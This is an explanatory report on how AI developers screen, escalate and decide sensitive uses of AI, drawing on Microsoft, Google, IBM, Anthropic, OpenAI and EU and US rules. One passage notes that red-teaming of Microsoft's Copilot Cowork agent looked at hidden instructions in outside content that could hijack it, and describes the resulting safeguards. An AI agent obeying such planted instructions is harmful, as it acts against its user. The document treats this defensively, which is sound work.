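# How AI developers decide which sensitive use requests get escalated review

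## How a request moves from intake to decision

In a sensitive use review, an AI developer decides whether a proposed use of AI may go ahead, and on what terms. The same face recognition software can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and a language model that summarises meeting notes can also rank job applicants. The developer therefore has to review the intended use as well as the model. A request is a proposal to build, sell, launch or use an AI system for a stated purpose. The requester is the person or team that submits it, and may be a customer or work for the developer.

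Specialists can examine only a fraction of these requests closely. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI releases for guidance in the year to June 2026, while a smaller central program reviewed just over 450 sensitive uses. Company policy marks these uses for extra review because they could seriously affect people. Developers therefore need a person or a form to select which requests get the closer review.

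### One customer, three purposes

Microsoft's training module for other organisations, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes one case in enough detail to follow it from report to decision. A law enforcement agency wanted to add a face recognition system to its existing ways of verifying identity. It wanted to use the system to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

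A Microsoft employee submitted all three purposes through a central reporting tool, which passed them to the local "Responsible AI Champ", an employee whose job includes explaining the company's AI policies to colleagues. The Champ worked with the account teams, the customer and the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's central AI policy office, to establish the facts and assess the risks. Under the procedure, the Champ also searches past cases for guidance on similar scenarios. All three purposes went up to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, a body of experts under the Aether Committee, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI.

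The working group decided each purpose separately. It would not support use in traffic stops, which it called premature because neither the technology nor the arrangements around it were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. The module mentions wrongful arrests and higher error rates for women and minorities. Microsoft explained the group's reasoning to the agency, which dropped the purpose. For the two prison purposes, the group allowed a proof of concept, a trial system short of full deployment, on the condition that people kept control over the system and that the agency and Microsoft set up a two-way feedback channel. The agency also had to train the staff who would work with the system and come back to Microsoft about any deployment beyond the two purposes.

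The customer and technology were the same throughout, so the setting must have made the difference. In 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly described what seem to be the same events, though neither source makes the connection. In VOA's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters report, Smith describes refusing a California agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, and agreeing to supply an American prison because the environment would be limited and the system would improve safety there. That reasoning is plausible because prison staff know who should be inside and can control the cameras. A guard can also recheck a failed match, while a false match at the roadside can end in an arrest.

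In Smith's account, the California agency wanted to run a face scan against a database of suspects at every traffic stop. The training module first describes the purpose of the stops' scans as checking drivers' identities, and only later, in explaining the refusal, as identifying "persons of interest". Comparing a driver with one licence photograph is a much narrower operation than searching a list of suspects. If both accounts concern the same request, its opening description considerably understated the proposed use, and a reviewer who stopped at "identity verification" could have approved it.

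The accounts also differ on how the matter ended. Microsoft's 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* says the company turned down the California deal, but in the training module the customer decides not to pursue the intended use. Both may be accurate. A developer that counts only formal refusals will underestimate the effect of its reviews, because some requesters withdraw after hearing the objections.

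This whole account comes from Microsoft, which chose the case as a teaching example. The module does not cover how the proof of concept performed or whether the agency followed the conditions.

### The general path

The case follows a path that other developers also use in some form. At intake, a request enters the process through a form or questionnaire. Triage then lets some requests proceed on standard terms and escalates the rest. In escalated review, specialists or a committee examine the request and can impose conditions or refuse it. Developers should recheck the decision later because systems and uses change. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, since replaced, told teams to compare their systems with the sensitive use definitions at least once a year.

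Reviewers can approve a request, approve it with conditions, narrow it, or refuse it, though they rarely give a plain yes or no. They can also combine these outcomes. The working group, for example, cut the agency's three purposes to two and attached conditions to both. Tracy Frey, then a director in Google's cloud AI business, described a similar range in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020). Google Cloud might restrict a product to one use, as it did when it released face recognition as a narrow service for recognising celebrities. It might also publish guidance with the launch, write limits into the terms of service, or drop the product.

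Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice, which produces a synthetic copy of a person's voice, shows how extensive the conditions on an approval can be. It went through several reviews before its wider release. Microsoft says customers must apply for access and state a use from an approved list, the speaker must consent, and technical checks help ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. Microsoft would not have had this way to sell a product that could plainly serve impersonators if its only options had been simple approval or refusal.

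In practice the stages overlap. Microsoft's Champ did triage and the first part of the review at the same time. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, places an "adjustment" stage before the decision. Reviewers recommend tests, such as a check for unfair bias, and propose mitigations, and the team changes its plan. The reviewers then judge the amended request. Google's reviewers also looked through a continuing pipeline of research papers, product ideas and other projects, so a project that no team submitted for review had at least some chance of being noticed.

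Two kinds of error can occur in this process. A miss is a request that needed escalated review but did not get it, or one that got it but that reviewers wrongly approved. A false alarm is a request that triage escalated unnecessarily. Suppose 5 of 100 requests need escalated review, and triage escalates 12, including 4 of those 5. That makes 8 false alarms and 1 miss. If reviewers then wrongly approve 1 of the 4, there are 2 misses. Better intake questions might have helped triage catch the first, but they would not have prevented the second, which was the reviewers' error.

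An escalated request that ends up approved is not necessarily a false alarm. The prison purposes were approved, but they needed the review because it produced the conditions. False alarms are easier for a developer to notice than misses, which are requests that should have been escalated but weren't. Reviewers see false alarms every week, and requesters complain about the delay. A miss looks like any other request that went through smoothly until someone rechecks it or somebody gets hurt. A developer that adjusts its process based only on complaints will probably end up escalating too few requests.

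### Four kinds of request

How much a developer can find out before deciding depends on who is asking and for what.

The face recognition case was a custom customer project, in which the developer's own staff build something for one client. Such projects made up nearly 30% of the sensitive use cases that Microsoft reviewed in the year to June 2026, and about a fifth of these projects concerned healthcare and life sciences. The developer knows the design because its engineers will produce it, and it can question the client directly. It knows much less about how the client's staff will use the system on real people after handover. The working group's conditions therefore dealt largely with the agency's conduct, such as training and feedback.

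Requests for adjusted safeguards are harder to assess because the customer is building its own application on the developer's model and wants some default protection loosened. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services refers to customers whom the company has approved for modified content filtering, which blocks certain inputs and outputs, or modified abuse monitoring, which looks for signs of misuse. The code also covers "Limited Access" services, which require registration and are open only to approved customers. Applicants for these services must disclose their intended use, and Microsoft checks it against acceptable uses it has defined in advance. In such cases the developer knows its own model very well but knows the application mostly from the applicant's answers. If it then agrees to reduce monitoring, it gives up some of the evidence that could later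 show those answers to be wrong. Of the four kinds of request, this one seems to depend most on the intake form.

When a developer launches its own product, it can inspect and test the system as much as it likes, but it has no single customer to question and must guess who will use the product and how. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that sends emails and manages calendars on a user's behalf, qualified for sensitive use review because it takes actions as well as answering questions. Reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, to identify the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team then ran its own tests for these risks. Cowork must now get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. More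 than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, helped evaluate Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices. Both products were released to a limited group of users first. A staged release lets reviewers learn some of what they couldn't know beforehand about how people use a product.

Last, staff may want to use another firm's tool. The developer knows the purpose and the users, who are its own employees, but it did not train or test the system and depends on the supplier's documentation. Microsoft's current Standard covers other firms' tools in a separate Deployer Chapter, the company's first. Teams must establish whether the tool's use is sensitive or restricted. A restricted use is one that policy bars or allows only under fixed conditions. Microsoft states that deployments in restricted categories cannot proceed and that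 sensitive ones go to review. The chapter also applies when Microsoft offers another firm's tool to the public on its own websites, where it has limited knowledge of both the system and the users.

### Who reviews, and at what level

At the time of the face recognition case, Microsoft could escalate a request through four levels. The local Champ and the Office of Responsible AI handled what they could. The working group took cases that lacked earlier guidance or needed more expertise. The full Aether Committee, the next level up, advised the company's senior leadership team, which decided novel, high-impact cases. The training module still describes this arrangement, but the company has since changed it.

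By 2023 the main work had moved to a Sensitive Uses team inside the Office of Responsible AI. Reporting was mandatory for any project that met the criteria. The team triaged each reported project, reviewed it with the project's staff and their Champion, and issued requirements it had to meet. Microsoft says a Sensitive Uses Panel, with members from engineering, research, human rights, policy, legal and customer-facing groups, advised on novel or especially high-impact cases.

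Under the 2026 arrangement, Microsoft keeps the central team, now called the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies program, and the Champions in the product groups. Much of the sorting of generative AI releases now happens before any specialist reviews them. Employees answer a few factual questions, and their answers automatically determine which requirements apply. Microsoft added quality checks on this sorting but has not published how often it goes wrong. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, led by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the whole program. The council can set direction on that schedule, but it could hardly decide requests routinely.

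Frey describes two separate review processes at Google Cloud, one for the products it builds and one for early-stage deals that involve custom work for a client. Deal reviews took place well before signing. Refusing a deal at that stage loses a prospective sale, whereas refusing after signing may mean breaking a contract, and by then the sales team has made promises to the client. The two processes also informed each other. Frey explains that because reviewers had already examined each generally available product in depth, a deal review could focus on what was unusual about the client's use.

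*How Google Cloud thinks about (Responsible Gen)AI*, a slide deck from about 2023 by Cooke, a Google policy lead, still lists both customer deal reviews and product reviews. It also shows the levels of review across Google as a whole: review committees in each product area, a central review committee, and an Advanced Technology Review Council. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a different account. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through the company's launch system and central expert risk reviews, and some also go through forums for particular kinds of application. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet board members, advises on long-term questions about highly capable AI. The report's description of governance covers only launches and does not mention customer deals. Google Cloud may well still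 review those deals, but the 2020 description is not reliable evidence of how it does so today.

IBM gives more of the decision to people near the requester. Each business unit has AI Ethics Focal Points, staff trained in AI ethics who act as the first contact. According to IBM (2024), they assess individual uses, reduce the risks they find, and forward projects "as necessary" to a central AI Ethics Board, which answers to a committee of the company's most senior leaders. They consider the type of data behind the technology, where it will operate, who will use it, and whether somebody could repurpose it for harm. IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* cites a case study by the research firm Gartner as showing that low-risk projects finish sooner under this system and that the board can handle the remaining cases more efficiently.

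IBM and Microsoft are likely to miss sensitive cases at different points. Microsoft's 2023 rules required staff to report every project that met the criteria, so the main risk was that an employee would fail to recognise a sensitive use or keep quiet about it. At IBM, a Focal Point can recognise a problem, judge it manageable and settle it locally, so the board may never hear of it. This is faster and draws on someone who knows the business, but it depends on Focal Points in different units applying roughly the same threshold. A developer can test that only by sampling the cases they did not forward.

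### Precedent

Many requests resemble earlier ones, so reviewers can use an earlier decision, or precedent, to settle a similar request without a new full review. At Microsoft, the Champ searched past cases for a precedent, and the case went to the working group if the search found nothing or the matter needed more expertise. Google likened its method to case law. Its reviewers applied earlier decisions during analysis, and each new decision could become a precedent. A council of senior executives made any decision that might affect several products.

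Suppose a second prison asks for the check-in system that Microsoft's working group allowed. The reviewer finds the earlier decision, confirms that the setting and the consequences of an error are the same, and attaches the same conditions. If the prison also wants to scan visitors, the earlier decision does not cover them, and the request needs its own review. Visitors are not in custody, the prison may have no reliable photographs of them, and a false match could bring a member of the public under suspicion. A reviewer can see this only if the file records the reasons for the first decision, not just that face recognition in a prison was approved.

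Frey doubted that a checklist could replace this kind of comparison. Frey had tried to write a decision tree that separated acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, as had almost everyone Frey knew who was starting on such work, and concluded that it was impossible because the technology, data, use and place combine differently each time. Microsoft's automatic routing is compatible with that view, because the routing questions determine which requirements apply to a release, and a person can still judge whether a sensitive use is acceptable. At Google Cloud, reviewers also used precedent in triage, changing which deals they considered in scope for review as the case law grew. This saves a great deal of effort, but a mistaken early decision can exclude a whole class of later requests from review.

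Decisions on individual requests sometimes lead to a general rule. Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses review of the California request helped persuade it that face recognition needed new laws. In June 2020, Smith announced that the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). IBM and Amazon had announced their own restrictions the same week, so Microsoft's case reviews alone do not explain the timing. Microsoft has prohibited the use of its Azure face recognition service by or for US police departments ever since. Its 2025 code of conduct also forbids police anywhere in the world to use real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn and dashboard cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

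A request like the agency's traffic stop proposal would therefore no longer need a committee. Triage staff could refuse it in a minute, and two reviewers would be unlikely to disagree about it. But a rule is less precise than the decision it grew out of. Microsoft's code also bars face recognition "by or for" any state or local police department in the United States. If the agency in the training case was such a department, the rule would now also bar its two prison uses, which the working group had reviewed separately and found acceptable. The traffic stop proposal was refused because the technology was premature, a reason that may stop applying. A developer that turns such a decision into a standing ban needs to record the reason with it, or nobody will know when to reconsider the ban.

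## Which uses are listed as sensitive

A standing ban, or the longer list of sensitive uses that guides triage, saves a committee's time only if the person sorting requests can tell which ones it covers. Developers and governments base these lists on the harm a use could do, the area of life it affects, or what the system can do. Most published lists mix these approaches, and they differ on whether some quite ordinary requests are sensitive. At Microsoft, listing a use means that requests for it get an internal review, while at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it mostly places duties on the customer.

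### Lists drawn by consequence

Microsoft treats a use as sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict people's human rights. Its examples are a system that prioritises access to healthcare, a safety alert system in an industrial workplace, and computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right of assembly.

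The safety alert system is meant to prevent injuries, but it presumably qualifies because workers will rely on it and may get hurt if it fails. A requester who looked only for harmful purposes would leave it out. The word "misuse" widens the criteria further, since the requester also has to consider what somebody else might do with the system.

Criteria like these can catch a use that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but people will disagree about what counts as "significant". If a team proposes a tool that assigns warehouse shifts, one Champion may consider a lost shift too small to affect anyone's life opportunities, while another may think of the worker whose rent depends on it. Examples reduce this problem. Microsoft's training module mentions law enforcement and policing under human rights, so an employee can recognise a police request without first working out which right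 is at stake. The company is also, in effect, adding a list of domains to its list of consequences, by turning its criteria and new legal requirements into shared internal definitions for areas such as healthcare, public services, mental health and biometric identification.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure, describes two other categories, restricted and unsupported uses. The Office of Responsible AI draws up the restricted uses and updates them periodically. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. For example, a transcription product tested only on clear office recordings might be unsupported for emergency calls. That use could also be sensitive, because a misheard address could lead to a death. An intake form therefore needs both labels,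 to record the evidence for the system as well as the stakes.

In its 2022 Standard, Microsoft told teams to record a restricted use in their impact assessment and follow the requirements attached to it, so "restricted" has not always meant "forbidden."

The US government classifies its own agencies' AI uses by their consequences. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget defined AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal. These requirements do not apply to private employers or landlords.

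### Lists drawn by domain

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, names eleven areas in which a recommendation from Claude counts as high-risk: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. The policy lists particular acts under each heading. The employment entry covers screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, and setting shifts, hours or pay, which settles the warehouse question.

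Earlier versions were closer to a list of sectors. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had seven entries and described them loosely, for example as anything "related to" legal interpretation or financial decisions. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company reworked the seven categories into the present eleven areas and added a separate list for hardware. The 2024 list had no entry for public benefits. It had one for news and other media content that customers generate and publish automatically, which Anthropic has since dropped.

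Both changes fit the new list's stated aim of protecting individuals. A false news story can mislead a million readers without being used to make a decision about any one of them. Anthropic bans disinformation and deceptive campaigns outright, which addresses some harms of that kind. A developer that copied only the eleven areas into its own triage would have no rule covering such harms.

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list overlaps heavily with Anthropic's, but far from completely. Anthropic's policy treats a private landlord's tool for ranking tenants as high-risk, but Annex III doesn't list it. Anthropic also includes the pricing of any type of insurance,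 whereas Annex III includes only life and health insurance. Annex III omits medical diagnosis because the Act covers it mainly through the EU's separate law on medical devices.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, without changing the obligations for the eight categories. Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system were not postponed and have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) projects that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

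Raposo (2026), who wanted lighter demands on high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. The lack of real change may be convenient for someone designing triage, since a list based on the eight areas today should still be usable when the duties begin.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, since replaced, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, housing, credit, insurance and essential government services. It also barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Under a licence test, the developer doesn't have to decide which advice is dangerous, but the advice it restricts varies by country. Anthropic avoids some of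 this variation by listing certain kinds of advice, such as tax advice, as high-risk everywhere. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, but needs a licence only where the law requires one.

### Lists drawn by capability

A robot arm can break someone's wrist in a hospital or in a biscuit factory. For hardware, Anthropic therefore asks what the equipment can do. The rules apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and falls into any of six groups:

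- It moves through space where people may be present.
- It applies enough force to injure someone.
- It controls hazardous energy or materials.
- It acts on the human body, for example by adjusting a drug dose.
- It controls safety systems such as alarms or emergency shutoffs.
- It runs industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public.

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person intervenes or the connection to Claude fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose, whatever the model's output. An engineer can check these requirements on a test bench, unlike the criterion "consequential impact". Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could at worst cause discomfort or inconvenience.

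According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Claude has taken on longer and more independent work over the past year. Much of that work happens in software, where the policy has no comparable list. An agent that pays invoices or deletes customer records can do serious damage without moving a physical object. For such agents, Anthropic relies on its general rules and holds the customer responsible for what the agent does through its tools.

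Microsoft sends some software agents to review because of what they can do. It said Copilot Cowork, the email and calendar agent, qualified because of its "agentic capabilities". None of the three published criteria obviously covers the agent, since an email assistant does not normally decide anyone's benefits or injure anybody. A reviewer can still connect it to the criteria by asking what it might do if someone misdirected it or its user gave it a more serious job.

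The finished product has safeguards against both. Cowork works only within the permissions its user already has, and it warns the user about suspected hidden instructions. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. That refusal keeps a general office tool out of employment decisions, which would fall directly under Microsoft's first criterion. Microsoft reports greater resistance to attacks and harmful outputs in its tests but gives no figures.

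Being an agent cannot have been enough to trigger a review. Microsoft classed 30% of its nearly 2,500 generative AI releases that year, about 750, as related to agentic AI. Just over 30% of its roughly 450 sensitive use cases, about 140, involved agents or similar autonomy. If the two counts cover roughly the same kinds of system, fewer than one in five agentic releases went to the central program. The counts may not match well, because the sensitive use cases include custom projects, but the gap is large. Reviewing every agentic release would have added around 600 cases and more than doubled the program's caseload.

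Microsoft has not published the finer rule that separates Cowork from the other agents. Since 2025 it has run an Emerging Technologies program, which studies capabilities such as memory and computer use before formal policy covers them, so part of the sorting may still depend on expert judgement. A developer without such experts could use narrower triggers, such as whether an agent can send messages outside the organisation, spend money or permanently delete data.

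### What a listing leads to

A customer can use Claude to rank job applicants without asking Anthropic for a review. Anthropic's policy requires the customer to have a qualified person meaningfully review each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and that person must have authority to change it. The customer must also tell applicants clearly that AI produced the recommendation. Once use begins, Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn, limit, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of one. As Rijo points out, the previous version of the policy provided for action once the company had learned of a violation, so the threshold for acting is now lower.

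The customer's most important duty, having a person review the applications, is probably also the hardest for Anthropic to check through monitoring. Anthropic may be able to see that somebody sent 400 CVs to Claude and got a ranking back, but it generally can't see whether a recruiter then read the applications or just invited the top ten.

Anthropic's list has no review step, which makes sense for a company whose customers mostly build their own products and never submit them for approval. Microsoft's review covers systems that Microsoft builds or deploys, including custom projects, where its staff can stop the work before release. Anyone who uses Anthropic's list for internal triage would need to add a review step.

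Some requests do reach Anthropic's staff. Its automatic safeguards block certain outputs in fields where the same knowledge can help or harm, such as security research. Customers in those fields can apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, which have separate eligibility criteria. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's policies barred national security or intelligence uses without the company's "review and approval". These provisions come closest to a sensitive use list in Microsoft's sense, because someone at the developer must decide before the use goes ahead.

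A listing under the EU Act creates legal duties around risk management, data governance and human oversight, mainly for the company that puts the system on the market. In most cases that company assesses its own system, so a use listed in Annex III doesn't need a regulator's approval. Microsoft uses its own program to identify early which products may fall into such legal categories. That seems sensible, since changing a product's purpose is expensive when it is nearly finished.

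### Assisting and deciding

Most of these lists aim at decisions about people, so they need a rule for systems that only help somebody decide. Anthropic excludes several kinds of work from its high-risk requirements:

- general information that is not applied to a person's circumstances
- explanations of a decision that a qualified person has already made
- internal drafting, research, summaries or analysis that is not itself the final recommendation
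- carrying out a decision that a person has already made
- applying a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgement about the individual.

Article 6(3) of the EU Act makes a similar distinction. A system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and meets one of four conditions. The first covers systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", which in recruitment might include putting CVs into a common format. The second covers systems that improve the result of completed human work, such as by tidying the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment. The third covers systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns, such as a manager's usual grading, provided they do not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper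 human review. The fourth covers preparatory work, such as translating documents before anyone assesses them.

The exemption does not apply to a system in an Annex III area that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A tool that scores applicants for suitability would therefore remain high-risk even if a recruiter made every final decision. A company that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market. In its own policy, Anthropic does not ask customers to record why they consider a use excluded.

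A recruiter might use a tool to reduce each of 400 job applications to three lines, read all the summaries, and open 40 applications in full. The tool doesn't rank anyone, but the recruiter sees only the summaries for the other 360 applicants. If a summary leaves out a qualification, that applicant may miss out on an interview. Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries seems to cover the tool. Under the EU Act, the tool might count as preparatory work, unless the summaries evaluate the candidates.

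The US test gives the most realistic answer because it depends on whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, and for those 360 people it was. But whether recruiters rely on the summaries that much depends on how they work, which nobody knows for certain when the request comes in. The requester will describe the summaries as an aid and may believe it. A developer could make approval conditional on a later count of how many full applications recruiters open, and reclassify the tool if the number is low.

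Where the law permits, Anthropic also allows some recommendations to be acted on without prior human review. The recommendation must be wholly favourable to the person, and it must be to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service, or grant or continue a public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions do not qualify.

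Suppose a benefits office runs 1,000 claims through Claude, which recommends 650 full grants, 150 partial awards and 200 refusals. If staff must review only the partial awards and refusals, they check 350 claims instead of 1,000, and the people most likely to suffer from a mistake still get a human reviewer. But some of the 650 grants may also be errors, and a claimant who wrongly receives a benefit may have to repay it two years later. Approvals can also affect other people. For example, giving one patient a place on a healthcare program with limited places can make someone else wait longer.

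The concession does not cover loans, job offers or tenancies. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but there are good reasons. A loan can ruin a borrower who should not have received it, and offering one candidate a job usually means rejecting the others.

### Terms for government customers

The rules that apply to a government may differ from Anthropic's public ones. The Anthropic policy allows the company to sign contracts with certain governmental customers that tailor the restrictions to their public mission and legal authority, but only if Anthropic judges the contract's own restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harms that the policy addresses. A triage employee who checks a government request against the public list alone can therefore get the wrong answer. The June 2024 version of the policy already included this exception in the same words.

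The clause leaves the choice to Anthropic, and in February 2026 the US defence department disputed how the company had used it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for the first and that the second was incompatible with democratic values. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use but wanted to be able to use the model for all lawful purposes. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security on February 27, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a brief entry by a third party that tracks company terms. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

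Going by those statements, the two sides were arguing more about who would decide future requests than about any pending request. The department wanted the law to set the limit, and Anthropic wanted its own list to set a stricter one. The official lists would not have settled this, because the EU Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the US memorandum leaves out national security systems. For these uses, the supplier's terms may be the only list discussed here that applies. Anthropic kept the government clause word for word in the policy that took effect in November.

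### Five requests compared

The table applies each list to the same five requests. The Microsoft column is for a system Microsoft builds itself, and the Anthropic and OpenAI columns are for customers building on those companies' models under the public terms. The EU column is for a system on sale in Europe, and the US column is for one used by a federal agency. The OpenAI column follows the October 2025 text. Few of the lists mention these exact products, so several entries are interpretations.

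| Request | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU AI Act | US federal memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener that ranks applicants | Sensitive: company review | High-risk: customer provides human review and disclosure | Allowed with human review | High-risk | High-impact if a principal basis for the decision |
| Benefits eligibility tool | Sensitive: company review | High-risk, but full grants need no prior human review | Allowed with human review | High-risk | High-impact if a principal basis for the decision |
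| Police face recognition on live street cameras | Sensitive; banned for US police and for mobile cameras | Banned | Banned | Banned with narrow exceptions | High-impact: allowed with safeguards |
| Agent that sends email | Reviewed, in the case of Cowork | Not high-risk; general rules apply | Not listed | Not high-risk; disclosure may apply | Usually not high-impact |
| Penetration-testing service | Unclear: depends on foreseeable misuse | Allowed with the system owner's permission; may need verification | Malicious or unsolicited testing banned | Not listed | Not listed as such |

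Every list covers the CV screener in some form, but they differ on who has to act. Microsoft's reviewers would examine the system before release. Anthropic would require its customer to organise human review and inform the applicants. Until this autumn, a firm selling such a tool to employers could argue that neither requirement applied to it, because Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current text omits that limit and explicitly names screening and ranking. The US memorandum would apply to a federal agency that uses the tool for hiring, but not to a supermarket.

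The EU Act and Anthropic both treat assessing eligibility for benefits as high-stakes, but they differ on favourable decisions. Under the Act, a system that assesses eligibility is high-risk whether it grants or refuses benefits, while Anthropic lets the customer act on full grants without prior review. Anthropic also excludes a tool that only applies a fixed rule, such as a minimum age and a period of residence. The exclusion does not cover a model that has to read letters and judge whether a claimant really cares for a disabled relative. Two products with the same name can therefore belong in different categories, so the requester has to explain how the tool reaches its answer.

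The lists differ most on police face recognition. Anthropic's public terms ban it, along with any use that makes or suggests decisions to investigate, arrest or sentence someone, even with a human reviewer. Under the US memorandum, agencies may use the technology with testing and oversight. The EU Act falls between the two, and its rules depend on the type of search. It bans law enforcement from identifying people live in public places, with narrow exceptions, and classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk. Its biometric entry does not cover confirming that people are who they claim to be. In the traffic stop case, going from checking a licence photograph to searching for suspects would therefore have changed the request's legal category.

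Anthropic has also changed the wording of its policy on police work. In 2024 the policy expressly allowed police to analyse data to find missing persons, as long as this did not violate anyone's liberties or rights. The current text has no such exception. It bans tracking people without their consent, which a missing person can't give, even when the tracking uses data collected earlier. Anthropic may not have meant to forbid these searches, since it said its 2025 rewording left the permitted uses unchanged. Triage staff would still have to ask someone whether such a search is allowed, or the police force would need a contract with its own terms.

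Only Microsoft's list clearly covers the email agent. The other lists cover decisions about people, and Anthropic's hardware rules cover machines. An ordinary email involves neither, but the content of an email can change that. If the agent sends a rejection that a manager has already decided on, Anthropic's exclusion for carrying out human decisions applies. If it reads the applications, chooses whom to reject and writes to them, it is also screening CVs. Anthropic also requires agents that communicate directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI. A developer that classifies the agent only at launch will miss later changes in its use unless it limits what the agent can do, as Microsoft did by having Cowork refuse to evaluate employees.

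In penetration testing, a specialist breaks into a system to find its weaknesses, and whether this is acceptable depends on permission. Anthropic bans finding or exploiting weaknesses without the system owner's authorisation, but allows the same work on the customer's own systems, with the owner's consent, or within an authorised scheme for reporting flaws. Lists based on domain or consequence handle this badly, because the tool, the commands and the possible damage may be identical with or without permission. Annex III has no entry for security testing as such, and Microsoft's criteria depend on how much misuse a reviewer considers foreseeable. A reviewer will escalate the request if they picture a stranger attacking a hospital network, but may not if they picture a consultant with a signed contract. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to see the contract and know whose systems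 it covers.

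## What to ask at intake

A penetration tester can produce a signed contract, but most requests arrive without a document that shows the use is legitimate, so triage staff have to rely on what the requester wrote on the intake form. If a question on the form is badly worded, staff can let a sensitive use through even when the requester is honest and the policy is clear.

The most useful questions are about facts the requester already knows, such as "Does the output affect who gets hired?" To answer a question like "Is this use high risk?" correctly, the requester has to know the policy's definition and apply it to their own project, usually while hoping for a quick approval. Suppose 100 teams submit tools that rank job applicants, and 20 of them think "high risk" refers to weapons and medical devices. Asking about risk would miss those 20 requests, whereas asking about hiring would miss a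 request only if the team misread the question or lied.

Asking for facts also leaves the judgement to policy staff, who do it for a living. They write a rule once, for example that anything affecting hiring goes to escalated review, and apply it to every request. If the policy changes, they can apply the new rule to old answers. When Anthropic included setting shifts, hours and pay in its high-risk list, a developer that followed the list could have searched its files for every tool that does this, provided its form had recorded what each tool does and not just an answer like "not high risk".

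The drawback of using rules to route requests is that mistakes become systematic. When requesters judge for themselves whether a use is sensitive, only some get it wrong. But if a routing rule leaves out tenancies, every tool that ranks tenants avoids escalated review, even when all the requesters tell the truth. Someone therefore has to test the rules as well as the requesters' answers.

### Microsoft's long form and its short one

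Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a 17-page form that accompanied the company's Standard of that year. The team describes its system in free text, then covers each intended use separately, with space to list ten groups of people and the benefits and harms to each. The team also rates each use on fixed scales, such as how complex the task is and how much control people keep. About two-thirds of the way through the form are three yes-or-no questions about sensitive uses, which Microsoft calls triggers. A trigger is a single fact that is enough by itself to send a request to escalated review, but Microsoft's questions are only partly about facts.

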